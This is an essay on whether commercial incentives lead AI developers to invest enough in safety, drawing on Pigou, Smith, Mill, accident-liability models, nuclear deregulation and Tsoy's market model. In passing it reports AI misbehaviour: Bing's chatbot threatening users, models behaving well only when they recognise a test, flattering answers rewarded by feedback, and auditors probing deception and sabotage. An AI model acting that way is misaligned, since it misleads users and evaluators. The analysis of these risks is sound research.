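# Commercial incentives and public safety in AI development

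## What it means for profit and public safety to coincide

The most capable AI systems come mainly from companies that sell access to them. These frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose models and earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that build products on those models. They also decide how long to test a model before release, what safeguards to put around it and how many researchers should study its dangers, and they pay for that work themselves. If they do too little of it, much of the damage falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it.

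The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, found that risk management by AI developers was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties. Where the law leaves the choice to companies, it matters a great deal whether the spending that suits them also suits everyone else. Economists can state that question fairly precisely.

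### Safety work and the people it protects

Safety work is anything a developer does to lower the chance or size of harm from its AI systems. It includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing, security against theft, research, and telling others what went wrong. Delaying a release also counts, and a month of extra testing costs the developer a month of sales. Some safety work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. Much of it addresses other dangers, such as a fraudster using an obedient model.

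Sometimes an AI system's mistakes harm its user. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The customer loses money and the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has good reason to want a better model from its supplier. Third parties are in a weaker position. Bengio and colleagues discuss the use of AI systems to make sexual images of people without their consent. The victim in such a case has no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. Other dangers could reach almost anyone, such as an AI system that helps an attacker build a biological weapon.

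Legal economists distinguish harm to a firm's customers from harm to strangers because a customer who knows about a danger can pay less or go elsewhere, whereas a stranger has no payment to withhold. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* covers the two groups in separate parts of its chapter on firms.

### Pigou and the uncharged cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill asked when the pursuit of private gain serves the public, and the English economist Arthur Pigou later gave the question a form that economists still use. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he compared what an extra unit of investment yields to the investor (its private net product) with what it yields to society as a whole (its social net product). Investors consider only the private net product, so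 where the two differ, they put too much money into some activities and too little into others.

Pigou considered cases in which one person, while doing a paid service for another, also helps or hurts outsiders, and there is no practical way to charge those who gain or compensate those who lose. Factory smoke, for example, dirties laundry, damages buildings and makes people burn lamps in the daytime. He therefore listed smoke prevention as an investment worth more to the town than to the factory owner who pays for it.

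AI developers often pay for safeguards that protect strangers from losing money or being hurt. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example of work that benefits people who don't pay for it. This is also true of safety research, because a published finding is close to a public good, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily be charged for.

A better contract between buyer and seller does not protect an injured person who is not a party to it. Pigou looked to the state to tax the harmful activity or pay a bounty for the helpful one. Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* observed that economists had largely followed Pigou, and it attacked his approach. It argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most to them jointly, wherever the law placed liability. This objection is serious when a factory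 affects a few neighbours, but weaker for a frontier AI developer, which affects several billion people, most of whom cannot yet know that they have anything to bargain about.

### A model of the spending decision

The usual model comes from the economics of accidents. In the entry *liability for accidents* (2008) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, the more a potential injurer spends on care, the less likely an accident becomes. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. An injurer who must pay for the whole harm every time has the same total to minimize, and so chooses that level of care.

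Most firms do not pay for the whole harm. The share of harm borne is the part of the expected harm that costs the firm money, whether through lost sales, damages, fines or insurance premiums. Write *s* for spending on safety, *p(s)* for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *H* for the loss if one happens, and *b* for the share of harm borne. Then:

- the firm minimises *s* + *b* × *p(s)* × *H*
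- society would minimise *s* + *p(s)* × *H*

The only difference is *b*. Suppose that the chance of an accident is 0.10/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the firm's spending on safety in millions of dollars, and that an accident would cause a loss of $1,000m. If the firm spends nothing, the risk is 10% and the expected harm is $100m. The first million halves the expected harm to $50m, and each further million reduces it by less.

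These figures are illustrative, but the shape of the curve has some support. Tsoy uses a curve from the same family, in which the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data. Tsoy's choice is based on neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows. Gordon and Loeb used a mathematically identical form in 2002 to model the risk of security breaches.

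With these numbers, society's total is *s* + 100/(1 + *s*). This is lowest when one more dollar of safety spending prevents one dollar of expected harm, which happens when (1 + *s*)² = 100, so *s* = 9. For a firm that bears a share *b* of the harm, the condition is (1 + *s*)² = 100*b*. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm therefore spends $4m, while one that bears 1% spends nothing, because its first dollar would save it only a dollar and each later dollar would save it less.

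| Share of harm borne | Firm's safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.0m | 1.0% | $10.0m | $19.0m |
| 50% | $6.1m | 1.4% | $14.1m | $20.2m |
| 25% | $4.0m | 2.0% | $20.0m | $24.0m |
| 10% | $2.2m | 3.2% | $31.6m | $33.8m |
| 1% | $0 | 10.0% | $100.0m | $100.0m |

The social best still leaves a 1% chance of a very expensive accident. To get below that, society would have to spend more than the extra safety was worth. (For a catastrophe that kills a large number of people, any figure for *H* is open to dispute, and this arithmetic becomes much less comfortable.)

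On a curve like this one, the losses to society are moderate until a firm bears almost none of the harm, when they become serious. A firm that bears half the harm spends a third less than it should, but the total cost to society rises by only about $1m. When the firm's share falls from 10% to 1%, the total cost rises by $66m.

### Direction and amount

People who say that profit and public safety coincide or conflict may be talking about direction or amount. The two coincide in direction when more safety work would raise both the firm's profit and public welfare. They coincide in amount when the level of safety work that maximises profit is also best for society.

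For the firm with a 25% share, its interest and the public's coincide in direction up to $4m of safety spending. The fourth million cuts expected harm by $5m and saves the firm $1.25m, so shareholders gain from it too. A fifth million would cut expected harm by a further $3.3m but save the firm only about $0.8m, so the firm stops at $4m, which is $5m short of the social best. An executive at this company could truthfully say that safety is good for business, even though the company spends less than half of what it should.

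The most profitable amount of safety matches the amount that is best for the public only under much stronger conditions. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* gives the standard condition for harm to strangers: damages should generally equal the harm. Firms then have reason to take appropriate care, and their prices reflect the full social cost of their products, so customers do not buy too much of a dangerous product just because it is cheap.

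A firm that would bear all the harm it causes can still spend the wrong amount on safety if it misjudges the risk. For example, if such a firm believes the starting risk is 2.5% when it is really 10%, it spends $4m, the same as the firm that bears a quarter of the harm and judges the risk correctly.

Informed people disagree widely about the risks of AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found in a theoretical model that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce these risks as much as would be best for society. They also considered a Pigouvian tax, which makes developers pay the social cost of their systems, but saw practical difficulties when developers disagree about the risk or are protected by limited liability. The May 2026 version of the paper concludes that such taxes do not achieve the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what each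 developer expects. It proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system to the public.

The share can also differ among companies in a product's supply chain. In Tsoy's model, a single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms, not the provider, pay for accidents. The provider gains from safety only because it can charge more for access to a safer model. Bargaining leaves it with a fraction of the value it creates, so it may invest too little in safety.

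*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same logic to tests of AI systems, arguing that a private producer captures only part of a test's social value and so invests less than a social planner would.

In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. When enough of them sell similar enough products, they also invest more than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which counts profits and what consumers get from their purchases but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that firms always underspend on preventing everyday errors, such as rude or unqualified answers, but it does not apply to large-scale dangers to third parties.

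### Why the share may be small for AI

Bengio and colleagues describe the problem as a market failure. They write that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Each of these features reduces the share of the harm that the company bears, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much.

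The share of harm a developer bears is easiest to calculate when the problem is tracing. If victims can identify the responsible developer one time in four, and it pays in full each time, it bears 25% of the harm. When damages are delayed, the share depends on how much more heavily the firm discounts the future than society does. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a firm values a dollar of damages due in fifteen years at about 24 cents today. At a social rate of 3%, the same dollar is worth about 64 cents, so the firm effectively bears about 37% of the harm. The share is harder to estimate for diffuse harm, but a loss of $20 each to a million people may well produce no lawsuit and few cancelled subscriptions.

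Competition also makes safety work more expensive for the firm. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer holding a model back for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar trade-off when competing with other countries. The lost sales cost society much less than they cost the developer, because the customers still get a product from another firm. If every $1m of safety work also shifted $1m in profit from the firm with a 25% share to its rivals, that firm's safety spending would drop from $4m to about $2.5m.

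This account is weaker evidence about AI companies than it may look. To support the claim that diffuse and delayed harms weaken incentives, Bengio and colleagues cite work on environmental policy, tobacco and short-termism in finance. The precedents are reasonable but come from other fields, and Bengio and colleagues are suitably cautious in writing that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch. Elsewhere they write more firmly that developers internalise only some of the potential cost of AI risks. It would help to know what share, because in the example above a developer that internalises half the cost would spend $6m on safety, while one that internalises a hundredth would spend nothing.

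Several channels determine how much of the harm comes back to the developer, and what it costs the developer to prevent it:

- Customers can refuse to buy a product that they expect to hurt them, or pay less for it.
- Reputation carries the cost of one accident over to later sales, provided that buyers hear about it and know whose product was at fault.
- Liability makes the developer pay damages to the people it injures, and insurance turns the prospect of damages into a premium.
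- Competition affects how many sales a developer gives up when it takes longer over safety.
- The choice of research matters because a developer can keep the gains from some kinds of safety work and not from others.
- Ownership settles who controls the company, and whether those people count losses that never reach its accounts.

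## Mill on when private interest serves the public

The idea that sellers serve the public by looking after themselves is much older than Pigou's work on externalities, and its best-known defenders attached conditions to it. Adam Smith relied on several of these conditions without listing them, and John Stuart Mill later set them out as exceptions to a rule that governments should leave people alone. Most of Mill's exceptions also apply to companies that sell AI.

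### Smith's butcher

Smith argued in "Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, that someone in a civilised society constantly needs the help of multitudes, but a whole life is barely long enough to make a few friends. People therefore offer each other bargains. We expect our dinner "not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker" but from their regard for their own interest.

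The butcher's self-interest protects people because customers can tell good meat from bad, or will find out soon after eating it, and can take their money to another butcher nearby. The meal also has little effect on anyone outside the household. Without these conditions, the butcher's self-interest would protect people much less.

Smith contrasted the customer with the beggar, who depends chiefly on other people's kindness. A stranger whom an AI system might injure is in a similar position and can appeal only to the law or to the humanity of the people who run the company.

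Smith's "invisible hand" passage in *The Wealth of Nations* is also more guarded than its reputation. He describes an investor who seeks only his own security and gain but promotes the public interest without meaning to. Smith says such a person "frequently" does more for society than when he intends to help it, which leaves room for cases where he does not.

Jacob Viner, in *Adam Smith and Laissez Faire* (1927), argued that Smith's earlier book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, contained an unqualified doctrine of natural harmony, and that *The Wealth of Nations* was the better book because it partly broke with that doctrine. Even in the earlier book, Smith held that self-interest had to conform to justice. He wrote that a man may run as hard as he can in the race for wealth, but the spectators lose patience if he jostles a competitor or throws him down.

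Smith also accepted legal limits. Elsewhere in *The Wealth of Nations*, he defended laws that require builders to put up party walls, which stop a fire from spreading between houses. A builder who leaves out the wall saves money but puts the neighbours at risk. Smith admitted that these laws violate natural liberty, but thought governments should restrain the liberty of a few people when it might endanger everyone else.

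### Joining interest to duty

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, thought that institutions should make it in people's interest to do their duty. In his plan for a privately run prison, he proposed charging the contractor a fixed sum for every prisoner who died. Even a contractor who cared nothing for the prisoners would then have a reason to keep them healthy. In the accident model, this charge increases the share of the harm that the contractor bears.

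In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that laws and social arrangements should align each person's interest as closely as possible with the interest of society as a whole. He also wanted education and public opinion to lead people to feel that their own happiness was connected with the general good.

The addition matters because laws rarely bring private interest fully into line with the public interest. An engineer who would be ashamed to release a dangerous model may argue for holding it back even if the company would never have to pay for the damage. Mill valued such feelings partly for what they lead people to do, though he did not think an act's motive determines whether it is right.

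### The case for leaving people alone

The final chapter of Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) is about the limits of government. Mill wanted laissez-faire to be the general practice and put the burden of proof on anyone who proposed an exception. He argued that people usually understand their own business better than officials do, and care more about the result. Even a very able government knows less than all the individuals in the country combined, and each new task adds to the state's power and distracts it from its other work. Mill also thought that people become more capable citizens by managing their own affairs, and he counted this among the strongest reasons for laissez-faire.

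Some of this applies to AI companies, whose engineers probably know more than any regulator about how to make their model refuse a dangerous request. But Mill separated means from ends. He granted that the person doing a job is generally the best judge of how to do it, then asked whether the buyer is always as good a judge of what the job should achieve. A company may know best how to make a model safer and still be a poor judge of how safe it needs to be.

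Mill also distinguished government commands backed by penalties from milder help, such as publishing information or setting up a public agency alongside private ones. He thought commands need a much stronger justification. On this view, a public body that tests AI models and publishes the results would be easier to defend than a law that forbids companies from releasing a model without permission.

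Harm to outsiders is a partly separate matter. Mill took it as agreed that governments should prohibit and punish conduct that clearly injures others through force, fraud or negligence, so he spent only a few lines on it. But he wrote that a "merely constructive or presumptive injury" does not justify legal interference. Many of the worst dangers from AI fall between clear and presumptive injury, because they have not yet happened and informed people disagree about how likely they are. A regulator and a developer could therefore both cite this chapter to support their positions.

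### Buyers, dependants and directors

Mill's first exception is for buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. He thought people were generally good judges of material goods for their own use, but not of education, because the people who most need it tend to want it least and would not know how to find it. The French economist Charles Dunoyer had argued that commercial success is the best proof that instruction suits the public. Mill replied that a medicine does no good if the patient refuses to take it, but that this does not mean the patient will choose the right one without help. He added that a commercial venture has to succeed quickly, while the public may need years to learn what something is worth.

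Mill's remedy was for the state to support good schools and require elementary instruction, without claiming a monopoly. He was mainly concerned with the cultivation of character, so applying the passage to software is a stretch. But the same question arises with AI, because demand will reward a developer for safety only if customers can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one.

Other people cannot choose for themselves because they are in someone else's power. Mill did not trust parents to always protect their children's interests, and wrote that freedom of contract for a child "is but another word for freedom of coercion". He applied the same reasoning to cruelty to animals. He refused to apply it to women, who he thought could manage their own affairs as well as men. Instead, he wanted to end the power that the law gave husbands over their wives.

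The same difficulty arises when one person buys an AI system and another is subject to its decisions, as when an employer uses software to sort job applicants. The developer's interest in pleasing the employer protects the applicants only as far as the employer's interests match theirs.

Mill also distrusted choices that people cannot take back. He thought an individual's judgement deserved deference when it rested on present experience, but much less when someone signed a lifelong contract without knowing what it involved. His main example was marriage. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the company cannot recall the copies. The case for trusting a company's judgement is stronger when it can still withdraw the model after something goes wrong.

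A further exception concerns companies whose owners leave the management to others. The directors of a joint-stock company are largely looking after other people's business, so they have less reason to manage it well than if it were their own. Mill noted that directors own shares too, but that their part of the gains from good management may be smaller than what they could get from mismanagement. Shareholders can dismiss directors but hardly ever do.

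Suppose an executive owns 2% of an AI developer that bears 25% of the harm from its products. The executive bears only 0.5% of the harm through those shares, and may also earn a bonus for releasing a model early. Even when safety is profitable for the company, the people who decide on a release must themselves stand to lose if it goes badly.

Mill thought that such companies, rather than the state, should do most of the work they could do tolerably well, because his other objections to a large government still applied. But he wanted conditions on practical monopolies, such as railways and canals, because the managers' own interest did not give the public enough security.

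### The nine-hour day

Mill drew particular attention to another exception, which he thought economists had neglected. In his example, factory workers could cut their day from ten hours to nine and still earn the same wages, provided they all did it. The shorter day would be in their interest as a class, but none of them could safely start alone, because a worker who stopped after nine hours while the others worked ten would lose either the job or a tenth of the pay.

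Mill gave only the hours and proportions. If a day's wage is ten shillings, one worker's choice looks like this:

| Worker's own hours | Pay if most others work nine | Pay if most others work ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 10 shillings | 9 shillings, or no job |
| Ten | About 11 shillings | 10 shillings |

A worker who would rather have an extra shilling than a free hour does better by working ten hours, whatever the others do. If most workers choose the shilling, they all end up working ten hours for ten shillings, when they could have earned the same money in nine.

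Mill thought a voluntary agreement to limit working hours would hold only if public opinion enforced it about as strictly as a law would. A few people working longer would do no harm, but he expected too many to do so. He therefore thought a legal limit would help workers act on their own judgement, though he did not recommend such a law in the circumstances of his time.

Mill applied the same reasoning to settlers in a new colony, who might all be better off if nobody took more land than they could cultivate. He also used it to explain laws against robbery. Everyone gains if nobody steals, but people have little reason not to steal when others are free to rob them.

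The corresponding condition for an AI developer is that it can spend longer on safety without losing its business to rivals that do not. The comparison is imperfect because much of the benefit of delaying releases would go to people other than the developers. Mill's workers would enjoy the free hour themselves, so they have a common interest that a law could protect. If all AI developers delayed their releases, they would all lose early sales. They would welcome a common limit only if they expected to bear enough of the harm from unsafe AI, or cared about it for other reasons.

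### Posterity, lighthouses and research

Some of Mill's exceptions concern people who are not party to any bargain. He described acts that individuals intend solely for their own benefit, but whose consequences extend indefinitely to the nation or to posterity. Only society as a whole, he thought, could provide for those wider interests. His example was colonisation, where he did not want the founders' private plans to settle the future of the nations that might grow from them. (He wrote of the land as unoccupied and paid almost no attention to the people already living there, who had the most to lose.)

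This is the closest Mill's list comes to the large-scale dangers of AI. A developer's interest would be an adequate guide only if the lasting effects of its systems fell mainly on the company and the people it deals with.

Mill also considered services that help many people but do not bring their providers adequate payment. A voyage of exploration may produce valuable information, but there is no way to charge everyone who later benefits from it. He thought the same was true of lighthouses, because nobody could make passing ships pay a toll as they used the light. He argued that without public money, much scientific research would depend on a few people with private fortunes, the right skills, and either great public spirit or a strong desire for fame.

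Ronald Coase later weakened the lighthouse example by pointing out that private owners had run some English lighthouses and collected tolls from ships in port. But those owners relied on the Crown's permission to levy the tolls, and Mill had accepted that people might build lighthouses if a compulsory levy rewarded them.

Mill thought that before governments took on such work, they should ask whether volunteers were likely to do it and whether volunteers would do it better than government. In safety research, private interest serves the public when a developer can collect enough from those who benefit to cover the cost.

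### Selling poison

Mill wrote more directly about dangerous products in *On Liberty*. He called trade "a social act" because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He supported free trade because he thought it gave people cheap and good products, not because of his principle of individual liberty. He thought restrictions on poisons raised a question of liberty for the buyer, not for the producer or seller. By this reasoning, an AI company that objects to a restriction would do better to point to the restriction's effect on users than to claim its own right to sell.

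If people bought poisons only to commit murder, Mill thought, it would be right to ban them. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect every buyer. He therefore considered several milder rules:

- He accepted warning labels, since a buyer cannot wish not to know that the product is poisonous.
- He accepted a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gives.
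- Where there was no prescription, he thought that the law might require a third person to be present.
- He rejected a rule requiring a medical certificate for every sale, because it would always make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes make them impossible.

The register would hardly hinder an honest buyer but would make it much harder to misuse the poison undetected. An AI developer could similarly publish a model's known dangers, check who is asking for its most hazardous capabilities and keep records of their use.

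However, a register deters only people who fear being caught, and it helps the authorities mainly after the crime. This is less reassuring if one buyer could kill thousands of people. A register also does nothing about an AI system that causes harm without any user intending it, whereas poison does nothing until someone handles it.

Later in the same chapter, Mill discussed sellers who profit when customers use too much of a product. He opposed banning alcohol, because people needed dealers to supply it for legitimate use. But he called the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" and thought it justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. The same argument could apply to an AI company that earns more when people spend unhealthy amounts of time with its chatbot.

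## Customers who pay for safe behaviour

The alcohol dealer in Mill's example profits when a customer drinks too much. A company that sells an AI system to businesses is more likely to lose sales if the system is unsafe, because many of the faults that make a system dangerous also make it a poor product. A lawyer has no use for a system that invents precedents. Neither a hospital nor an accounts department wants a system that deletes files after its user told it to leave them alone. This overlap is the best reason to expect profit to push developers towards safety work.

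### How safety research became a selling point

The method that did most to make chatbots saleable began as research on alignment. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but find hard to specify. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A separate model learned to predict the answers, and the robot practised whatever this model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

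In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue text fluently but often failed to do what its user asked. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to each request. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers used its scores to train GPT-3 further.

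When the trained and untrained models were the same size, the contractors preferred the trained one about 85% of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer had to come from text the user supplied, the trained models invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, an example of an alignment tax, but the researchers reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November. Other leading developers adopted similar methods, and would have had good commercial reasons to do so even if they cared nothing about alignment.

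Better obedience mainly protects the user, though. Other people benefit from it only if the user means no harm. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, the trained models produced more toxic text than the original GPT-3 did.

### The commercial argument for alignment

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) extended the commercial argument to AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI to work on alignment, argued that people who wanted to build AGI quickly should spend far more on alignment, even if their goal was profit or staying ahead of China.

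Aschenbrenner argued that human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad, and nobody can reliably check 100,000 lines of code from a superhuman system. A developer with no better method would struggle to show that its system was safe. He also expected the public to start taking the danger seriously as suddenly as Americans did with covid, which most of them ignored in February 2020, a few weeks before the lockdowns. He thought journalists, employees, company boards and governments would then oppose the release of any system that many experts thought might kill everyone. He compared the developer of such a system to a drug company that asks a regulator to approve a product with a similar risk.

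Aschenbrenner noted that a convincing solution would be extremely valuable even if the lack of one prevented deployment in only half of possible futures. If a system would earn $100 billion once deployed but had a 50% chance of never being deployed, a solution that removed that risk would be worth up to $50 billion to the system's owner.

In this argument, alignment is profitable mostly because governments and the public, rather than customers, might refuse to accept a product without it. The argument therefore depends on their judgement, and Aschenbrenner expected their response to be clumsy and possibly useless. He also complained that developers were planning to improvise. If alignment was already that valuable to them, they had not recognised it, and a company that misjudges its own interest can neglect safety just as badly as one that bears little of the harm.

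By 2026, some people thought the market had already done much of what Aschenbrenner wanted. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026) described meeting someone who feared competition would lead AI companies to skimp on testing. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, answered that the pressure to release new models had also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

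Rinehart's main evidence is Petri, an automated auditor. One model holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or help with misuse, and another scores the results. Jan Leike, by then head of alignment at Anthropic, said this gave the company its first measure of alignment to improve against, though an imperfect one. Rinehart reported that misalignment fell sharply on this measure during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more capable. He also drew on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people seldom know in advance what will make them safer and have to search for it. A company that keeps building, testing and correcting its systems learns things it would miss if it stopped.

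The falling scores are good news, but they do not show that competition caused them. Rinehart gave no figures, and he made an exception of xAI, which competes with the other three companies and so faces much the same commercial pressure. The same pattern could appear if staff at some companies care more about alignment than staff at others. A score that developers train against may also improve faster than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Rinehart warned that the trend might not survive the next large jump in capability. Wildavsky's approach works best for mistakes that people survive and can correct.

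### What the buyer can check

A common reply to the commercial argument is that buyers pay for a system that *appears* to do what they want. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love for a journalist, and the story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. Any company would spend money to avoid a repeat. It has much less commercial reason to check whether its model behaves well only because it recognises a test, since such a model sells just as well until it misbehaves.

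Human feedback has the same weakness. It rewards answers that people approve of, which are usually good but can also be flattering, or wrong in ways that nobody catches. If a developer fixes only the faults that customers complain about, the faults customers never see will remain, and the developer can mistake the lack of complaints for safety.

Customers also have trouble noticing rare faults. Suppose a business gives its AI system 10,000 tasks a month, and the system makes a certain dangerous mistake once in ten million tasks. The business would see the mistake about once in 83 years. If 10,000 similar businesses use the same system, the mistake happens about ten times a month across all of them. The developer could find the pattern if it looked, but hardly any single customer would see enough to demand a fix.

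The commercial argument still holds for ordinary work. A customer who buys a program that looks correct but fails in use will lose money, find out why and complain. Customers' self-interest therefore guards well against frequent mistakes that soon hurt them. Such mistakes probably account for most of what goes wrong with AI systems at work, though not for the worst that could. The research that customers reward is also the least likely to run short of money.

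### Profit-seeking owners of nuclear reactors

American nuclear power is an unusually good test of how safety changes when profit starts to matter more to the owners. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and price-regulated utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that these companies would ignore it.

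Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that changed hands with the change over the same years at those that did not, so that nationwide improvements would not count in the new owners' favour. State laws largely determined which reactors changed hands, and the two groups had similar safety records before the transfers began. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, gave these estimates for 103 reactors:

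| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

The adjustment for output matters because the new owners ran their reactors for more of the year, and a running reactor has more chances for something to go wrong. The unadjusted estimates are imprecise because these events are rare. The average reactor had slightly less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year. The estimates still make an increase of more than about 6% in shutdowns or enforcement actions unlikely. After the adjustment, the reductions in shutdowns and enforcement actions are statistically significant, but the evidence on fires is weaker.

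Hausman's explanation is that owners lose a lot of money when a reactor is idle. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run. Her dissertation cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.05 cents for steam plants that burn fossil fuels. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor can sell its electricity for 4.05 cents, each day of shutdown costs its owner about $450,000 in lost margin. A shutdown cost a regulated utility less, because it could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers. Hausman suggested that the new owners therefore improved their maintenance and management. She cited a newspaper report that one of them flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to repair a generator.

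Reactor owners took care because accidents interrupted their sales. Customers' preferences had no influence, because nobody can tell which reactor produced their electricity. An AI developer has a similar incentive when a fault would force it to withdraw a model that earns millions of dollars a day.

But a safety problem interrupts a reactor's sales partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the plant to shut down. Hausman (2014) stressed this in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, and wrote that the result might not hold if safety regulation became less strict. She also warned that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one, and that an owner who is about to close a plant may skip repairs. The comparison with AI is much weaker where no regulator can make a developer lose income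 over a safety problem.

Some maintenance prevents both shutdowns and accidents, so owners will do much of it out of self-interest, though less than would be best for society. Other precautions, such as guarding the site and managing used fuel, protect the public but don't help keep the reactor running. Hausman acknowledged that a change of owner could increase the danger in these areas without regulatory oversight. Similarly, safeguards that stop an AI system from helping someone build a biological weapon protect the public but don't make the system work any better for the developer's other customers.

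The improvement itself is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found much smaller and less significant effects, and no significant effect when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same volume of the journal. The new owners do not seem to have made the reactors noticeably more dangerous, which is better than many people had feared.

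### One provider and many firms

Reactor owners lose the sales themselves when a plant shuts down. An AI developer often sells to another company, which deals with the public and takes the blame when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies a language model to *m* competing firms, and the firms pay for any accidents. The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
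2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

At each step, the companies take account of what will happen later. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is *c* = *a* + *b*/*k^β*, where *k* is the safety level of its version of the model. The safety level is *k* = *x* + *n^ρ*. The symbols mean:

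- *x* is the amount of safety data that the firm adds, and *n* is the amount that the provider has used.
- *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for the provider's data being less relevant to the firm's business. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data are worth 10 of the firm's own.
- *a* is the cost that remains however much safety training the model gets, including ordinary production costs.
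- *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. (It is an amount of money here, and no longer the share of harm borne.)
- *β* describes how quickly accidents become rarer as the safety level rises. If *β* is 1, doubling the safety level halves this part of the cost.

Each unit of data costs the firm *λ*. What the firm gains from it depends on *A*, the profit that the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. The firm wants to minimise its accident losses plus its spending on data, or *Ab*/*k^β* + *λx*. It stops adding data when another unit would save exactly what it costs, which gives:

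*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

If *β* is 1, the firm wants a safety level equal to the square root of *bA*/*λ*, so accidents have to become four times as expensive before it wants twice as much safety. If *bA* is 10,000 and *λ* is 1, for example, the firm wants a safety level of 100. It adds 80 if the provider's training already supplies 20, and nothing if the training supplies 100 or more.

Under competition, a firm with a safer model has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes benefit the firm but add nothing to the industry's total profit, so competing firms choose more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Whether they also choose more than is best for market welfare depends on how many firms there are and how similar their products are.

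Tsoy measures similarity by a number between 0 and 1, called substitutability. With substitutability at 0.5 and *β* at 1, the formulas give the following safety levels, on a scale where two competing firms choose 100:

| Competing firms | Level the firms choose | Best for joint profit | Best for market welfare | Firms' choice as a share of the best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 | 87% |
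| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 | 97% |
| 7 | 75 | 43 | 75 | 100% |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 | 103% |

The percentage is higher with ten firms than with two, but each of the ten chooses a lower level of safety, 67 instead of 100. Each firm sells less in a crowded market, so it saves less by making its model safer. The percentage rises because the level that is best for market welfare falls even faster than the level firms choose.

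In an appendix, Tsoy adds the harm to consumers that market welfare omits and firms don't already pay for. If this harm equals the firms' accident costs that training can reduce, and shrinks at the same rate as the model gets safer, ten firms choose about 76% of the best level instead of 103%, and two firms choose 67% instead of 87%. Counting this harm can therefore remove the result that competing firms spend too much on safety.

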